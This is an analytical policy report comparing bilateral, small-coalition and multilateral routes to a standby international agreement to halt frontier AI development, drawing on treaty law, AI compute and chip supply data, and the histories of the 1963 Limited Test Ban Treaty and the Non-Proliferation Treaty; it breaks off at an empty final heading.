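# Bilateral-first and multilateral-first routes to a standby agreement on halting AI development

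## What a standby AI halt agreement is and who could negotiate it first

A standby agreement on halting AI development is an international agreement in which states settle the text in advance, but the main duties begin only when a stated trigger or a later decision activates them. The main duty here would be to halt training or research that would make frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means whichever general-purpose AI systems are the most capable at a given time. As of December 2026, no group of states has concluded such an agreement, so the question of who should write the first one is still open.

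States would negotiate an ordinary halt treaty, unlike a standby agreement, because they had already decided to stop, and the halt would begin on signature or soon after. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet, but they argue that leaders who suddenly want to act will need measures already prepared. A standby agreement would go further than a draft because governments would already have accepted the text.

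A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to sign a treaty that would limit AI only if and when models came close to posing global threats. A government that expects dangerous AI in three years and one that expects it in ten could both sign such a treaty, because it would demand little of the sceptic until the limits took effect. The hardest argument would then be over what should trigger the limits and who decides that the moment has come. Scher and colleagues also point out that models trained with a fixed amount of computing power become more capable as methods improve, so a limit that looks cautious in 2026 could be lax by the time anyone activates it. The states that write the treaty will therefore need to decide who can amend it.

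### Three routes to a text

On the bilateral-first route, the United States and China agree on the text and then open it to other states. This is attractive because the two governments can settle it without waiting for everybody else, and their AI developers matter most. The worry is that other states receive a finished document and have little reason to regard it as fair.

A small-coalition-first agreement starts with a few states, which may include both the United States and China, one of them, or neither. Willing governments can begin even if Washington and Beijing are not ready to negotiate, but if either is missing, the agreement may not bind the companies it is meant to cover.

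Multilateral-first means that all interested states negotiate from the start, usually in a UN body. The appeal is legitimacy, because few states would have to be persuaded that rules they did not write are fair and ought to be followed. The drawback is that a large negotiation is slow, and a single determined government can often hold it up.

These labels describe only who writes the text, since other states can join later. Three powers wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and over a hundred states joined. The distinction between the routes is also blurry. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a scenario in which the NATO members and China sign. That is 33 countries, which is more than a handful but far fewer than a UN conference would involve.

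### From a draft to a binding treaty

Whoever writes it, a treaty passes through roughly the same stages. The rules come mostly from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. (The United States signed that convention and never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law.)

1. Negotiation. Delegations bargain over the wording.
2. Adoption, which fixes the wording. The default is that every state that took part in drafting must consent. At an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless they choose a different rule. Arms control bodies often do choose one, namely consensus, and then any delegation can block.
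3. Signature. A signature usually announces an intention to join and does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. A signatory must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it makes up its mind.
4. Ratification, the formal consent to be bound. In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, though presidents also conclude executive agreements without that vote. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Treaties can sit at this stage for years.
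5. Entry into force, the moment when the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Most treaties set a participation threshold: a number of ratifications, or a list of particular states that must ratify first.
6. Accession, by which a state joins a treaty after others have written and signed it.

Under a standby agreement, entry into force would start only the preparatory duties, such as declaring data centres or admitting inspectors. The halt would begin at a further stage, activation.

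A low participation threshold brings the treaty into force early with few members, but a state may hesitate to ratify if its main rival can stay outside the treaty. A threshold that names the key states removes that fear, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty from ever taking effect. Accession poses a separate difficulty, because a state that accedes takes the text more or less as written, while an original party, meaning a state that wrote the treaty, may keep special rights such as a veto on amendments.

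### States that do not consent

None of these stages binds a state that stays out. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. An outsider takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the outsider accepts it expressly in writing (article 35). Rights are easier to confer, because an outsider is presumed to agree to them unless it indicates otherwise (article 36). Once an outsider has accepted an obligation, the parties generally cannot change or cancel it without that state's consent (article 37).

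Under Article 38, a treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary international law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice indicated that wide participation in a treaty might turn its rule into custom, provided that the participants included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For a halt on AI, those would be the states with advanced AI industries, so custom is little help in binding the states that matter most if they stay out of the treaty.

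A text that Washington and Beijing agreed would place no legal duty on France or the United Arab Emirates. The two powers could commit to putting pressure on other states, for example by refusing to sell them chips, but those states would still have no legal duty to join. Scher and colleagues predict that pressure and inducements would be enough to bring nearly all other states into a coalition that included both powers, with sanctions in reserve.

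States outside a treaty can also weaken it among the states that joined. The dangerous ones are usually called holdouts, meaning states that could defeat the treaty's purpose and either refuse to join or delay to get better terms. Article 62 of the convention lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have.

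### What "ready" means

Calling a standby agreement "ready" could mean that its text is agreed, that it binds the states that matter, or that its parties can activate it at short notice. An agreement can be ready in one of these senses but not the others, and a route that is faster to one can be slower to another.

An agreed text is the easiest to achieve, and the bilateral route has an advantage here because only two delegations have to be satisfied. The text binds the states that matter only if they ratify it. Two powers might ratify quickly and then spend years persuading the others to join. A multilateral text would take longer to negotiate, but more of the necessary states would have helped write it, and some might ratify sooner as a result. The US Senate might reject the agreement under either route, in which case it would make no difference who had drafted it.

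To activate a halt at short notice, the parties need a fast decision procedure. They also need physical preparation, because a halt that nobody can check is unlikely to hold between rivals, and inspectors cannot check chips they have not located. Data centre construction times suggest how short the notice must be. Finke cites about four months for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and twelve months for the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. If the parties needed a year to activate a halt, a competitor could build a new site in that time.

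Small groups look better here, though not in every respect. Scher and colleagues start with a council of just the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must approve the change. But if activation requires both countries' consent, either can keep even a well-prepared agreement dormant. A larger council that votes by majority would be slower to convene but harder for one power to block. However, a great power might never ratify a treaty that let other countries vote to halt its AI industry.

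### The states that a halt needs

A halt needs a small number of states: those whose companies build frontier AI, those where the computing power is located, and those that make the chips.

American companies have the leading AI models, and Chinese companies are months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities and hardware, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data that run to about the start of 2026. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year had similar results, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, was about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months.

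Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a commentator's analysis, estimated that it was still perhaps three to five months behind. In October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3's successor scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model capability. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was weaker at cyberattacks, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

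A fair estimate of the American lead is therefore three to nine months, with about six months a reasonable middle. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. This is consistent with the other figures, since a small difference in score can still take months to make up. Either way, neither power can halt alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a unilateral American pause would gain around six months.

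The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American halt would also slow Chinese developers, and the pause would provide more time than the lag suggests. However, the committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, and Kimi K3's results suggest that Moonshot has considerable skill of its own.

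The two powers also could not halt indefinitely without others. Scher and colleagues thought the next closest actor would catch up in "a couple of years", but it might take less time. On Epoch AI's index, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, though with a wide margin of error.

Computing power is distributed much less evenly than model quality. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and some 18% everywhere else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts by owner instead, put Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and five American companies at over 70%. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and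 computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025, which is a problem for any halt that relies on knowing where the chips are.

Four more governments matter because their companies supply AI chips or what is needed to make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, fabricates most of the chips in American AI data centres. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* puts the Korean companies' share of that memory at about 80% and Japan's share of wafers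 at 55%, but it is an anonymous chart and a weak source for exact numbers.

Suppliers of memory chips can have a lot of leverage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

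A halt that works through chips therefore needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan more than it needs most UN members. On the bilateral-first route, the United States and China would ask all four to help enforce a text that the four had not written. A small coalition could include them in the negotiations. Taiwan is the hardest to include on every route, because it has no UN seat and China, which claims it as Chinese territory, would almost certainly refuse to sign beside it as an equal. Fisheries treaties have avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity" rather than a state. Alternatively, Taiwan could stay outside the treaty and apply matching export rules under its own law.

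## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963: three powers wrote it and over a hundred states joined

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it in Moscow in ten days in July 1963, and more than a hundred other states then joined a text they had not written. This precedent supports letting a few powers go first less than it first appears to, because the same three governments had been trying to agree on a test ban since 1958, and for most of that time no other state took part in the talks.

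### Five years of talks, then ten days

The talks grew out of public alarm about fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and to people on a nearby atoll. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the following month. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, negotiations began in May 1955 in a UN subcommittee of the three powers plus Canada and France. For several years the Western governments would accept a test ban only as part of a wider arms control package. Talks devoted to a test ban started in 1958.

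| Phase | Governments | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, Geneva | 8 | 1 July to 21 August 1958 | 7 weeks |
| Three-power conference, Geneva | 3 | 31 October 1958 to 29 January 1962 | 39 months |
| Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, Geneva | 18 | March 1962 to June 1963, when the three powers announced separate talks | 15 months |
| Moscow talks | 3 | 15 to 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
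| Signature to entry into force | 3 | 5 August to 10 October 1963 | 66 days |

At the experts' conference, scientists from both blocs agreed that 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships could monitor a ban, provided that inspectors could visit a site when instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The three powers then suspended testing and began negotiating in Geneva.

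The three powers soon got stuck on inspections. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over the control system's operations, while the United States wanted inspections to be as automatic as possible. In January 1959 the Americans announced new seismic data suggesting that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical findings. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the Soviets had good reason to doubt the numbers. A US Air Force office had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and secrecy hid the mistake for years.

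Even so, by the spring of 1960 the three governments had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be subject to a temporary moratorium. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the moratorium would last. They had a chance to do so at a summit in Paris in May, but lost it when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, concluded that by mid-1960 the design of the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle, because both sides had compromised so much on it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and the conference adjourned in January 1962 without a treaty.

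The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, made up of five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned states, then took over but did no better. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two drafts. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other left out underground tests and required none. The Soviet Union rejected both. The two sides later narrowed their dispute to three inspections a year against seven, but got no further. A misunderstanding made things worse. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed that the chief American negotiator had offered two to four inspections in a private conversation with no interpreter present, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

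On the first day of the three-power talks in Moscow, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing and turned to the ban that needed no inspectors. The delegations initialled a text on 25 July. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force when the three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October.

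### Why the last round was fast

Three delegations failed for 39 months and then succeeded in ten days, so something other than their number must have changed.

Leaving out underground tests made a quick treaty possible. The United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994) explains that the three powers settled for a narrower ban because each could check it by national means, without inspectors on foreign soil. But the Western governments had offered a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time, so the narrower scope does not explain why Khrushchev wanted a treaty in July 1963.

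Part of the explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two superpowers came close to nuclear war. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's history of test-ban diplomacy, suggests that without that shock the talks might have dragged on for years. This is plausible, but the effect was slow. Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by President Kennedy in June then improved the atmosphere.

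Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China. In a telegram of 18 July, Harriman guessed that Khrushchev wanted as many states as possible to join so that China would be isolated in its refusal. This was only one negotiator's theory, but the timing fits, because Chinese envoys were in talks with the Soviet leadership at about the same time and were attacking its policies.

The negotiators also had a text to start from. Harriman insisted on presenting the limited draft of 27 August 1962, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, by Harriman and Fisher, describes a drafting committee working through the draft's preamble and six articles. The Soviet side accepted most of the draft but objected to two provisions, one allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and one on withdrawal. On 17 July the Americans gave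 up the provision on peaceful explosions to keep the one on withdrawal.

The American and British draft is the closest thing in this history to a standby agreement. The two governments wrote it when the Soviet Union would not accept it, and it was ready eleven months later when the Soviet Union changed its position. This is a good argument for drafting early, whichever group does it.

The small number of negotiators did matter in the final days. Hailsham had instructions to accept whatever limited ban the Americans and Soviets agreed on, so in practice only two sides had to be satisfied. Those two sides could trade one clause for another within three days. They could also set aside the non-aggression pact that the Soviet Union wanted, which might have been harder with the other European governments present. Having fewer negotiators probably saved months rather than years, though we can't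 know how long eighteen delegations would have taken once Khrushchev was willing to agree.

An AI halt would be harder to narrow in the same way. Satellites can spot the construction of a very large data centre, much as aircraft could sample the debris of an atmospheric test. Research inside a building, like an underground explosion, is harder to detect from outside, and a ban on it would reopen the argument about inspectors.

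### How other states came in

The treaty, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has only five articles. Article III lets any state sign, or accede later, without an admission test, and the treaty binds each new party from the day it deposits its ratification or accession. Only the three original parties had to ratify before the treaty entered into force, so no other state could delay it.

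Earlier drafts had been much more demanding. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the United States proposed in 1960 that a control commission should decide whether another state's membership was essential. The Western draft of 1961 required 21 control posts in Asia outside the Soviet Union within five years and let parties withdraw if the posts were not there, so in practice China would have had to join. The 1963 ban had no control posts, so the three powers could drop this condition. That helped them reach a treaty quickly, because China was the state most likely to refuse.

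Diplomatic recognition was another difficulty. The United States did not recognise East Germany or the People's Republic of China, and the Soviet Union did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan. If one government had received all the ratifications, some states would have had to send theirs to a government that did not recognise them. The treaty therefore names all three original parties as depositaries, the governments that receive and record ratifications.

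In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him Moscow would refuse a ratification from Taiwan but would make no public statement if Washington accepted it. Harriman reserved the same right to refuse ratifications from regimes that the United States did not recognise. They did not put this understanding in writing, and each took back a letter he had handed over. East Germany could thus join through Moscow without American recognition, and it published the treaty in its law gazette in April 1964.

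The same device might let Taiwan join an AI halt by depositing its accession in Washington. This would be harder than in 1963, however, because China, unlike the Soviet Union, claims Taiwan, and it would be one of the governments agreeing to overlook the accession.

The treaty had 117 parties by January 1991 and 122 by mid-1994. The UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* lists South Africa as acceding on the day the treaty entered into force, Rwanda 12 days later and Suriname in 1993. Most of these states gave up very little by joining, since they had no nuclear weapons to test, and joining helped protect them from other countries' fallout. Many governments had also asked for a ban. According to Johnson, 37 non-nuclear states demanded at the UN in late 1962 that atmospheric testing end by the start of 1963.

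So the three powers wrote the text in response to a demand that other states had already made in public. The long list of members is therefore weaker evidence that states will accept any text the great powers propose. Most states have no frontier AI developer either, so they would give up little directly in a halt. But they might lose access to better systems they had hoped to use, and so far nothing like the campaign against fallout has led them to ask for a halt.

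### France and China stay out

The negotiators expected holdouts and included the withdrawal clause partly because of them. The draft of August 1962 allowed a party to leave if another country's nuclear test threatened its security. Gromyko objected, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, that sovereign states could leave anyway and that it was inappropriate to point a finger at an unnamed state. The Soviet alternative would have let any party leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, and the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* warned that the Senate would undoubtedly reject it.

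Article IV of the final text lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In an AI halt, the same notice period would give the other parties little time to respond, since it is slightly shorter than the four months that Finke gives for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre.

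France was the first test of whether other states would join. The Soviet draft had listed it as an original signatory, but Khrushchev agreed on 15 July to drop it and seek its accession later. This was fortunate because the final text required every original party to ratify before the treaty took effect, so France could have blocked it. Harriman told Gromyko a week later that Kennedy was anxious for France to join, but it never did. France had maintained since 1959 that it would keep testing until there was agreement on nuclear disarmament, including an end to weapons production and a ban on possession. In 1991 its delegate was still telling the United Nations that a test ban could only follow disarmament.

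China also refused. In a statement of 31 July 1963, the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the monopoly of three nuclear powers, and proposed a conference of all the world's heads of government to ban nuclear weapons altogether. Burr and Montford report that both holdouts saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. China had another reason for suspicion, because Kennedy hoped the treaty would put pressure on its weapons programme and had told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against it.

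France and China probably would not have joined in 1963 even if all states had negotiated the text. France had taken part in the UN subcommittee of 1955 and the experts' conference of 1958, and it still insisted on disarmament first. China was about to test its first bomb. Writing the text without them gave both governments a better argument for refusing, but they had strong military reasons to refuse anyway.

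China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing in Moscow, and held 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, though that figure may include four earlier ones in Algeria. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand, citing the treaty, took it to the International Court of Justice. The court never decided whether the ban on atmospheric tests bound a state outside the treaty, because France announced that it had ended them.

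The treaty greatly reduced fallout. The two holdouts conducted roughly 70 atmospheric tests in 16 years, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States had conducted an estimated 132 between September 1961 and the end of 1962, on Johnson's figures. But the treaty did not stop China from getting the bomb, which had been one of Kennedy's main aims, and it did little to slow the arms race, because the three powers went on testing underground.

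The harm from fallout grows with the amount released, so stopping most of it prevents most of the harm. A halt on frontier AI might not work this way. If the fear is that a single system could escape human control, one capable outsider that builds such a system would defeat the purpose of the halt, even if every other state complied. The parties in 1963 could also tolerate holdouts because they were well ahead and could keep improving their own weapons through underground tests. States that had really halted AI development could not keep improving their systems, so an outsider that continued would gain on them.

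The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer parallel, because the three powers had stopped all their tests. France, which was outside the moratorium, began testing in February 1960. In May 1961, after the fourth French test, the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume its own. At the end of August it announced that it would resume, although France had not tested again. Its real reasons were probably broader, but the French tests had given it a ready excuse.

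### The 1991 attempt to widen the ban

Article II of the treaty lets any party propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference to consider it. To pass, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three original parties, which gives each of those three a veto that no other party has. Once a majority has ratified the amendment, again including those three, it binds every party, even those that voted against it.

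In the preamble, the three powers had promised further negotiations towards ending all nuclear tests "for all time". In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia tried to achieve this by proposing, under Article II, to extend the ban to underground tests. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, had organised the effort, and by March 1989 enough governments had backed it to oblige the three powers to call a conference.

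The amendment conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, with 100 of the 117 parties present. Most of them favoured the amendment as the quickest way to a complete ban, but the United States and Britain made clear they would block it. They and other opponents argued that a simple amendment could not properly address verification of underground tests, and that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the right place to negotiate. Verification was a real problem, as the years before 1963 had shown, but Britain also said openly later in 1991 that it needed underground tests to keep its own weapons up to date.

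The amendment never came to a vote, so nobody formally cast a veto. The conference voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions and Britain and the United States opposed, to let its president continue consultations and reconvene it later. Johnson points out that the veto did not apply to this procedural decision, and thinks the decision gave the non-aligned states useful leverage over the next few years. Negotiations on a separate Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994, more than 30 years after the three powers had promised to keep working towards such a ban.

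Giving the United States and China a veto over amendments to an AI halt treaty would have a clear attraction, because neither is likely to ratify a treaty that other states could tighten against its will. If the two agreed, a rule like Article II would also let them and a majority of the parties update the limits for everyone as training methods improved. But either power could block an update if an outdated limit suited it, even if the other parties called a conference and most of them supported the change.

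## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a US–Soviet draft taken to a wider committee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft together, but before anyone signed it they took it to a committee of other states and then to the UN General Assembly. The treaty therefore mixes the bilateral-first and multilateral-first routes. The consultations took about ten months, and the other states won some useful concessions. Nearly every state eventually joined, though many members still regard the treaty as unfair.

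### Two identical drafts

The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law (2012) traces the idea of the treaty to October 1958, when Ireland, rather than either superpower, asked the General Assembly to consider the spread of nuclear weapons as a separate issue. In November 1965 the Assembly called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Other governments thus had a written standard of fairness almost two years before they saw a joint draft.

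Most of the delay came from a dispute between the superpowers. The United States had been planning a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union and most European states opposed it. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the United States could not proceed with a treaty until it decided to drop this plan, and serious drafting began only in 1967.

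The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which had failed to produce a test ban a few years earlier. They negotiated in private and tabled identical drafts on 24 August 1967. The drafts had no article on disarmament and left blank the article on safeguards, the inspections that check whether a state is diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Western European governments wanted to keep their own inspection system, Euratom, but the Soviet Union did not trust it because all of Euratom's members belonged to NATO. In an American cable held by the National Security Archive, an official worried that the co-chairs might have to go to New York with the safeguards article still blank, or in three versions.

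| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Separate American and Soviet drafts | From August 1965 |
| Identical drafts, without safeguards | 24 August 1967 |
| Complete joint draft | 18 January 1968 |
| Revised joint draft | 11 March 1968 |
| Debate in the General Assembly's First Committee | 26 April to 10 June 1968 |
| General Assembly vote | 12 June 1968 |
| Opening for signature | 1 July 1968 |
| Entry into force | 5 March 1970 |

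Consultation added less than the ten months between the identical drafts and the signing, because the co-chairs spent part of that time on safeguards, which they would have had to settle anyway. The treaty then took another 20 months to enter into force, compared with 66 days for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Unlike the test ban, it required ratification by 40 other states as well as the three original parties.

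The General Assembly could not make the treaty binding. It "commended" the text and asked the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to open it for signature. The vote was 95 in favour and four against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia), with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). On the first day 62 countries signed, according to a note printed with the resolution.

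The UN vote on the treaty was a poor predictor of what states did next. Israel and Pakistan voted for the treaty but never joined it. South Africa also voted for it, then built six nuclear weapons before dismantling them and joining in 1991. France abstained but later joined. A large UN majority for an AI halt text would therefore be weak evidence that the states that matter would ratify it.

### What the other states won and did not get

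The U.S. State Department's history of the talks lists amendments to the August draft from nine governments: Brazil, Britain, Italy, Japan (which was not a member of the committee), Mexico, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Mexico had the most success. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the disarmament article to the fear among non-nuclear states that the treaty would freeze them "indefinitely into second class status". Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented his proposals in September 1967, and Washington authorised its negotiators to raise several of them with the Soviets. The changes largely moved promises from the preamble into the body of the treaty, which would make them binding.

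| What non-nuclear states asked for | What they got in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | Article VI: a duty to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, with no deadline and no named measures |
| Civilian nuclear technology | Article IV: an "inalienable right" to peaceful uses, and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge |
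| A limited term | 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty |
| Regular reviews | A conference after five years, and further ones every five years if a majority wanted them |
| Their own nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours | Refused. Article V promised them the benefits of such explosions at low cost |
| A binding promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them | Nothing in the treaty. A Security Council resolution a week after the vote welcomed promises to help victims of a nuclear attack |
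| The same inspections for nuclear powers | Nothing in the treaty. The United States and Britain offered to open civilian sites voluntarily |

One delegate, who had called the August draft a sound basis that could be improved, told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (1968) that the new, longer text was better. *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a contemporary study, describes how the sponsors accepted several further amendments in New York to meet the wishes of non-nuclear states. The National Security Archive's documents show that American diplomats tried to prevent a last round of Mexican amendments there and only partly succeeded.

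However, the nuclear powers gave up little at the time by making the concessions on disarmament and peaceful uses. British officials worried far more about nuclear sharing in NATO and about safeguards than about either article, and Article VI, on disarmament, committed the nuclear powers only to negotiate.

The treaty's limited term gave the other members more leverage, because the nuclear powers would one day need their votes to extend it. On 11 April 1995, six days before the extension conference opened, a Security Council resolution noted coordinated assurances against nuclear attack from all five nuclear powers, according to NTI, a US non-profit group. The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had made a condition of their support. In return, the members agreed "without a vote" to extend the treaty indefinitely,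 as a summary of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) records, so the non-nuclear members could not use the same leverage again.

An AI halt text could include a limited term for the same reason. States that had not written the text would be reassured that they could demand changes at renewal. But an active halt might lapse because of an unrelated dispute, and a developer could use even a short gap. Keeping the duties in force until the parties agreed on a replacement would be safer, though it would weaken those states' leverage.

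### Two classes of member

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Jonathan Hunt's history, *The Nuclear Club*, calls them "legacy members". A state that first tested a device after that date could not qualify, whatever its size or security needs.

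Critics object that the treaty assigns duties by the date of a country's first nuclear test rather than by any principle. Members that had refrained from testing permanently gave up a right to nuclear weapons that the others kept. V. C. Trivedi, who represented India in Geneva, argued that existing arsenals were a form of proliferation, so a treaty that stopped only newcomers would leave the more dangerous half of the problem unaddressed. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's 1998 tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2007 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said that India had stayed out because the treaty was flawed and did not provide for universal, non-discriminatory treatment.

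India had a security motive too. American officials recorded that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open with China on one border and Pakistan on another. But governments with much less reason to want a bomb made the same complaint about status. Italian officials objected to "second-class status". The French Foreign Ministry's note *The question of the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (April 1968) warned that the treaty would "legalize discrimination between States", even though France already had the bomb and stood to gain from this discrimination.

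On the day the drafts appeared, President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer the complaint that the treaty was unfair in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967). He said that even one nuclear nation was too many, but that the issue now was whether the nations would keep a bad situation from getting worse. This is a good argument for signing the treaty, but it does not make the treaty fair.

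Stronger evidence for the treaty came later, from its results. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, counts 190 governments that have ratified the treaty. In the mid-1960s, US intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, only five more countries have built them since then: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave its weapons up.

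How much of this the treaty achieved is uncertain. The National Security Archive cites two Norwegian analysts, Maerli and Lodgaard, who think many more states would have acquired nuclear weapons without the treaty. It also cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who credits the treaty with some successes but suspects that leaders' concern for their political survival at home mattered more. The treaty's wide membership also doesn't prove that members thought its rules were fair, since some had no wish for a bomb and others joined under pressure.

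Unlike the NPT, which let the two states that drafted it go on building weapons, a halt on frontier AI would fall hardest on the United States and China, because they have the most development to stop. That should make it easier for other states to accept. But a halt would also freeze the American and Chinese lead. If both kept their best existing systems and other states could not build anything as good, the fear of permanent second-class status would be just as strong. A common capability limit would be easier to defend than a list of privileged states, though a limit set just above the best American and Chinese systems would have much the same effect.

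### Holdouts and late joiners

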